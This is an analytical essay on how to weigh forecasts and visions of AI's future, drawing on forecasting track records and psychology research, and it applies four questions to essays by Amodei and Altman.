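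People sometimes treat one failed prediction as a reason to doubt unrelated ones. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. Radiologists are still in demand, and Hinton has admitted the mistake. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job* (Bolt, 2026), published in the conservative outlet Townhall, uses the mistake as a reason to doubt wider fears about AI. The mistake is fair evidence that new technology changes workplaces slowly, but it has little bearing on Hinton's other worry, that a superintelligence might not obey people.

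### Expecting too little

Unlike Ehrlich's predictions, recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world politics, expected far too little progress, as did the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

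Todd was among those who underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Even *AI 2027* underestimated AI companies' earnings. It predicted that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

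Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. So by October the story was doing better than most experts' forecasts, though newspapers had treated it as an embarrassment in January.

His results don't mean that every AI forecast should be earlier. Many of the tests he used measure similar skills, so a single mistake about the pace of progress could produce several misses in the same direction. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the best was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half.

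Forecasts that underestimate AI are harder to prove wrong, because they often have no date. Luu checked the claims of a popular critic of the industry in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue rose from $165 billion that year to $201 billion in 2025, but Zitron could still say that it will die later. A person who says AGI is decades away can't be proved wrong until it arrives, while everyone knows when to check a forecast for 2027.

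A forecaster can make predictions easier to check. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the major predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay, in which he expected AGI by 2027. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to judge, and one was clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade. The scorecard also gives the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

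Anthropic's prediction will be harder to grade. In March 2025 the company told the American government that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected the prediction to prove clearly false by the middle of 2027, but found it unclear what probability Anthropic had in mind, because some of the company's statements suggested more than 50% and others less. If the date passes without such a system, readers will know that the prediction failed but not how confident the company was.

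## Why audiences trust some visions and suspect others

Anthropic predicted Nobel-level AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and people who read this in March 2025 had to decide how far to trust it long before they could check it. A good forecasting record makes an author easier to trust, but most people who publish visions of AI don't have one. Readers have to judge by the text and what they know of the author's motives, so they can trust or distrust a vision for reasons that have little to do with whether it comes true.

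### Narrow estimates

People often prefer a narrow estimate that is slightly wrong to a broad one that is right. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies of such choices, and *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) gives an example. Participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". They knew the correct answer was 159, which only the broad estimate included, but 90% of them thought the narrow one was better.

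Their choice is easy to defend. An estimate that misses by nine countries is good enough for most purposes, while "50 to 300" tells people almost nothing. Yaniv and Foster call this a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure accuracy by comparing the error with the width of the estimate:

(t − m) / g,

where t is the true answer, m is the middle of the estimate and g is its width. By this measure, someone who says 120 to 140 is wrong by about 1.5 widths and someone who says 130 to 132 is wrong by 14, though both are about equally far from 159.

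A simple formula can combine the two considerations. Suppose that a reader's dissatisfaction with an estimate is

|t − m| / g + a × ln g,

where a is how much the reader minds vagueness. This comes to 1.4 + 2.3a for "140 to 150" and 0.06 + 5.5a for "50 to 300", so the reader will prefer the narrow estimate if a is above about 0.42. If the true answer had been 250, a would have to be above about 3.2.

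Someone reading a forecast about AI can't yet tell whether it is accurate, only how narrow it is. Yaniv and Foster point out that forecasters get credit for being informative as soon as people hear the forecast, but must wait to get credit for accuracy. An author who says "2027" therefore has an immediate advantage over one who says "some time this century".

Precision is a reasonable clue to knowledge, up to a point. Yaniv and Foster gave about 130 people 42 general-knowledge questions and found that narrower estimates tended to be closer to the truth. Part of this may reflect differences in scale, because an estimate of a mountain's height in feet will have both a larger width and a larger error than an estimate of a date. But the ranges that people were supposed to be 95% sure of contained the right answer only 43% of the time. The typical person would have had to make them 17 times as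 wide to reach 95%.

People who make narrow guesses about the future may not be overconfident. In a co-written essay, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern argues that people who answer a question under uncertainty are often making a useful guess, accepting some risk of being wrong to say something informative. If so, readers are wrong to treat a narrow guess as a confident belief.

The choice of units can affect trust. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that people have more confidence in an estimate given in finer units, so "365 days" sounds more reliable than "1 year". The effect disappeared when people doubted that the speaker was being cooperative, roughly meaning that the speaker was trying to be truthful, relevant and no more exact than their knowledge allowed.

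In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.000085 gallons of water, but he gives no source or method for this very precise figure. Readers who trust OpenAI will probably assume that its engineers measured it carefully, while those who don't may wonder what counts as an average query. In either case, the figure isn't evidence for his predictions about robots.

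### Concrete wording

In 2010 the psychologists Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported that people are more likely to believe concretely worded statements. They gave 46 people 52 obscure claims, half of them true, each worded either concretely or abstractly. One false claim, for example, was worded either as Dickens "wrote" a certain play or as the play "is by" Dickens. On average, people rated the concrete versions as truer, by 0.48 standard deviations of the within-person difference in ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 68% of people found the concrete versions more believable.

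The effect nearly vanished in larger experiments. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the study with 246 people in classrooms and 220 online, after consulting Hansen about the materials. On a six-point scale, the classroom group rated the concrete statements 3.57 on average and the abstract ones 3.54. The online group's averages were 3.66 and 3.63. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both studies were large enough to rule out an effect even half the size of the original.

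A writer therefore can't expect to win much trust by replacing "is by" with "wrote". Both versions of each statement in these experiments made the same claim, so the results don't show whether a whole scene is more believable than an abstract summary. A scene usually adds claims, and these can backfire, as the 14-month wait for a specialist did with some participants.

### Candidates who stay vague

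Politicians often avoid precision, which seems odd if readers like it. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, tested whether vagueness loses votes. They asked 1,001 Americans to place their views on government services on a seven-point scale, from a large increase to a large decrease. Participants then chose between two imaginary candidates, one who took a single position on the scale and one who covered three neighbouring positions, for instance by promising to increase services without saying how much.

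On average, the vague candidates did as well as the precise ones. Tomz and Van Houweling also tested replacing a precise candidate with a vague one centred on the same position. The vague candidate gained 0.8 percentage points when neither candidate had a party label and 2.1 points when one was labelled a Democrat and the other a Republican. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

Vagueness helped candidates more clearly within their own party, where it gained them 5.3 points, and on balance it lost them nothing among the other party's supporters. People placed a vague candidate from their own party about a third of a scale point closer to their own position than the middle of the candidate's range. They did not place vague candidates from the other party significantly farther away than the middle of the range. A vague candidate can therefore appeal to supporters who disagree with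 one another, because each assumes the candidate's views are close to their own.

Vagueness did hurt candidates in one situation. When candidates had no party labels and were centred on the same position, only 32% of participants chose the vague one. Participants then had little to compare except how clear each candidate was.

Results from real politics are less favourable to vagueness. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None*, Simas tested the effect of Kamala Harris's unclear position on health insurance before the 2020 election. Being unclear gave Harris little or no advantage over two Democratic rivals, and among some participants it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren. Christine Cahill studied elections to the House of Representatives and concluded that politicians should aim for clarity and consistency.

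The reason for the vagueness seems to matter. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, ran similar experiments with 1,593 German voters. A party shown as a three-point range on an 11-point left-right scale did as well as a party shown at a single point, with 49.5% of the vote. But when a description said the party's leaders had avoided taking positions during the campaign, only 25% chose it. A party split between two camps got about 29%. Tiemann suggests voters were judging the parties' integrity and competence more than their likely policies.

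When Tiemann described the three-point range in words, mentioning "some amount of unclarity", about 40% chose the vague party. Tiemann does not count this as a loss, because votes also split 60 to 40 between a left-wing and a right-wing party when both were precise. But if the precise party was on the left as often as on the right, as the random design implies, the result should be compared with an even split, and the word "unclarity" may have reduced the vague party's share by ten points.

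If readers treat AI companies as German voters treated parties, they will more easily forgive a company that expects superintelligence "between 2028 and 2035" than one that promises abundance but won't say who will own the machines. The first company's forecast resembles naming a range, while the second company is more like the party whose leaders avoid taking positions.

### Leaders who describe a scene

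Research on organisations seems to support making visions specific. Carton, Murphy and Clark, in *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future* (2014), tested whether groups work better when their leaders describe a goal in words that people can picture. Everyone pictures much the same thing on hearing "make children laugh", whereas "satisfy customers" could mean almost anything. They also predicted that a long list of values would spoil the effect. Given five values, a doctor might think the vision is about efficiency while a nurse thinks it is about quality.

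Researchers collected vision statements from the websites of 151 California hospitals and scored each for imagery. They measured performance by how many heart attack patients avoided readmission within 30 days, which depends partly on how well doctors and nurses coordinate. More imagery was associated with better results when a hospital listed few values, but the association weakened as the list grew. An experiment in which 62 groups of employees designed toys also supported this pattern.

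The hospital results can't show that better statements caused better care, since a well-run hospital may also write better statements. But the experiment makes a causal effect more believable.

These findings are compatible with the research on candidates. Voters disagree about goals, and each votes alone, so it doesn't matter if two supporters of a candidate imagine different policies. But the staff of a hospital or a toy company share a task, and if they imagine different goals, their work won't fit together.

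Tomz and Van Houweling varied precision about policy, while Carton and colleagues varied vividness. A vision can easily be vivid but vague about policy, for example if it describes a girl walking home safely at night without mentioning the police budget. Similarly, readers can picture Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for powerful AI, regardless of who they think should control it.

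Neither study measured trust directly. People can vote for a candidate they only half believe, or work well towards a goal they doubt the company will reach. The studies are therefore better evidence of how vagueness and imagery affect a speaker's success than of how honest they make the speaker seem.

An AI company may also make vague promises without trying to hide anything. According to Knowledge at Wharton, later research by Carton and Brian Lucas found that leaders write abstract visions mainly because people think abstractly about the distant future. In the research described in Quartz's *Why “visionary” language from leaders can sometimes backfire*, people's response to grand, long-term language depended on how close they felt to the leader. Such language could put off people who felt close to the leader and had more immediate problems.

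### What a speaker's interest should change

People tend to trust speakers who argue against their own interests. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for stricter courts, but not when he argued for more lenient ones. Like the criminal arguing for leniency, the head of an AI company who promises wonderful results from AI stands to benefit from being believed.

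A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the speaker's interest should matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will end most cancer within a decade. An AI company would be 90% likely to publish an essay predicting this if it were true, and 80% likely if it were false, because the essay attracts investors either way. After seeing that the essay exists, the reader should put the chance at

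(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%.

A cancer researcher with nothing to gain might be 40% likely to write the essay if the claim were true and 10% likely if it were false. The same calculation then gives about a 63% chance that the claim is true.

When a company has a stake in the AI future it describes, its essay is only weak evidence that this future will happen, but the company's self-interest doesn't make the prediction less likely to be true. Self-interest also doesn't weaken arguments that readers can check for themselves, so an interested speaker has more need to give reasons than a neutral one.

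### *Machines of Loving Grace*

Amodei begins *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of AI. He argues that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's actions now can greatly change the risks. He worries that AI companies sound like propagandists when they list benefits, and he thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising investments one already holds. He dislikes it when company leaders talk like prophets leading people to salvation. He also thinks a science-fiction tone, with uploaded minds and space travel, makes people take the claims less seriously.

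Amodei opens his essay by admitting a vested interest, which probably makes readers trust him more. Research on mock trials has found that jurors mind a damaging fact less when the side it hurts mentions it first. But admitting the interest doesn't remove it, and an equally honest essay without the admission would deserve as much belief.

"Machines of Loving Grace" includes many details because, Dario Amodei says, a concrete vision does more for discussion than a hedged, abstract one, even if most of the details turn out wrong. The essay is most specific about "powerful AI", which it defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

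The essay is also specific about biology, where Amodei gives a causal path:

1. About one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
2. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same ones repeatedly, which suggests that they depend on skill more than luck.
3. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes in general.
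4. Many more talented researchers, including artificial ones, could therefore raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

His main prediction for biology is that researchers working at ten times the usual rate would make 50 to 100 years' worth of discoveries in five to ten years. He also lists things that would slow them down, such as the time cells take to grow and the length of clinical trials.

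A biologist can dispute each step of this reasoning without having to guess at Amodei's motives. For example, people who make several great discoveries may have better laboratories and more money as well as more skill. Hindsight also makes it easy to see that someone could have discovered CRISPR sooner, but it is harder to say which of today's thousands of odd findings deserves attention.

Amodei is much less specific about work. He expects that people's current way of earning a living will eventually stop making sense, but leaves the question of what should replace it to a wider public debate. His readers disagree strongly on that question, so he may gain from vagueness, as a candidate with divided supporters can. It is also the question that readers worried about losing their jobs most want him to answer.

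### Sales pitch or missing step

EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, an admiring review on a site for lawyers, rejects the "cynics" who called the essay a sales pitch to raise more money. The cynics had some grounds for suspicion, since the press had reported shortly before the essay was published that Anthropic was seeking new investment. But Anthropic nearly always needs investment, so almost any publication date would have looked suspicious.

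Others objected to what the essay leaves out. It assumes people have already made powerful AI safe and describes what might follow. The physicist Max Tegmark attacked Amodei's proposal that democracies should work together to stay ahead in AI, arguing that nobody can win such a race without knowing how to control what they build. This criticism would be just as strong if Amodei had no financial interest in AI. Some people in AI safety thought Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, should have written more plainly about that risk.

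Amodei's essay doesn't estimate whether the AI will be safe, and this omission damages it more than the charge of salesmanship does. Readers can discount a salesman's confidence, but without that estimate they can't work out from the essay how likely the future it describes is. Amodei says openly that he is describing what happens if everything goes right, so the essay is a vision with some conditional forecasts inside it.

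Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* is roughly a tenth as long as Amodei's essay and gives fewer reasons. Altman doesn't discuss his own interest in being believed. He doesn't argue that his robot-building robots would be cheap or reliable enough, whereas Amodei discusses at length what might slow biology down. Altman admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear and says the world will get rich so quickly that people can consider new policies, but he doesn't choose any. Both men describe what machines will do far more precisely than how the money will be distributed.

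Nobody appears to have tested how much the author's name affects readers' trust in a long essay about the future of AI, though it would be easy to do. Researchers could give everyone the same passage, attributing it to the head of an AI company for some readers, a university biologist for others and nobody for the rest. They could then ask how likely the predictions seemed and, separately, how honest the author seemed.

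### Whether warnings meet the same suspicion

AI companies also meet suspicion when they warn of danger, though the accusations are different. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also claiming that the product is powerful. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, responded to an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described his fears. Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means shaping the rules to suit oneself, for instance so that smaller rivals can't afford to follow them.

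A warning is better evidence than a promise if it could hurt the speaker's interests. An AI company that tells customers its product might help terrorists could lose sales, and a law requiring outside testing would delay its models. But the company might accept this harm if its rivals would suffer more. Readers can learn more from what the company asks for than from how worried it sounds. For example, a request for rules that would bind the largest companies and exempt small ones is hard to explain as an attempt to crush small rivals.

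In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which is about AI's dangers, Amodei argues for limited rules now and says stronger action should wait for better evidence of imminent, concrete danger and "enough specificity about the danger" to write rules that might work. Requiring specificity is sensible for a law, since officials can't enforce a ban on something nobody can describe. But it also suits a company that would rather not face strict rules yet, and a danger could become urgent before anyone can describe it precisely.

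In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz wrote that Amodei's essay was good in many respects but had major problems, and that overall it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. He guessed that Amodei was writing for people who know only the basics and are "willing to listen given the source". Such readers may find the head of an AI company more credible because he has seen the technology up close and has reasons to play down its dangers. Sacks, however, thought that running an AI company gave Amodei a motive to exaggerate those dangers.

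Critics on both sides can attribute almost anything an AI company publishes to self-interest. If the company describes benefits, they can call it advertising. If it describes dangers, they can say it is seeking favourable rules or showing off, and if it publishes nothing, they can say it is hiding something. Because these suspicions apply whatever the company writes, they can't help readers decide which essays to believe.

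### Four questions for any vision

A reader can learn more by putting the same questions to every vision, whoever wrote it:

1. What does the author commit to?
2. Who gains if people believe it?
3. Which steps does the author argue for, and which does the author only state?
4. What would show that it was wrong, and by when?

The table applies them to one prediction from each of the two hopeful essays.

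| Question | Amodei on biology | Altman on robots |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 50 to 100 years of progress within five to ten years of powerful AI | Useful robots "may" arrive in 2027; robots that build robots come later, with no date |
| Who gains | Anthropic and its investors, but also patients if the essay speeds up research | OpenAI and its investors, and robot makers |
| Steps argued | Why more intelligence would speed up discovery | Almost none |
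| Steps only stated | That the AI will be safe | That robots can run mines, factories and lorries |
| What would show it wrong | Ten years of powerful AI with little more medical progress than usual | Hardly anything, because of "may" and the missing date |

Amodei's prediction does better, but its ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, and people may never agree on when that was. His definition includes proving unsolved theorems, which AI has now done, and writing extremely good novels, which is a matter of taste. Someone defending the prediction in 2036 could say that the ten years had started late. Amodei could prevent this by naming a few measurable signs that powerful AI has arrived, or by predicting how many major discoveries biologists will make in a particular year.

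A reader should use the answer to the second question to decide how carefully to check the third and fourth, not whether to believe the vision. An essay from a company that would gain a great deal is hardly evidence if it gives no reasons for any of its steps. If it gives reasons that outside experts can test, the reader can wait to hear what those experts find.
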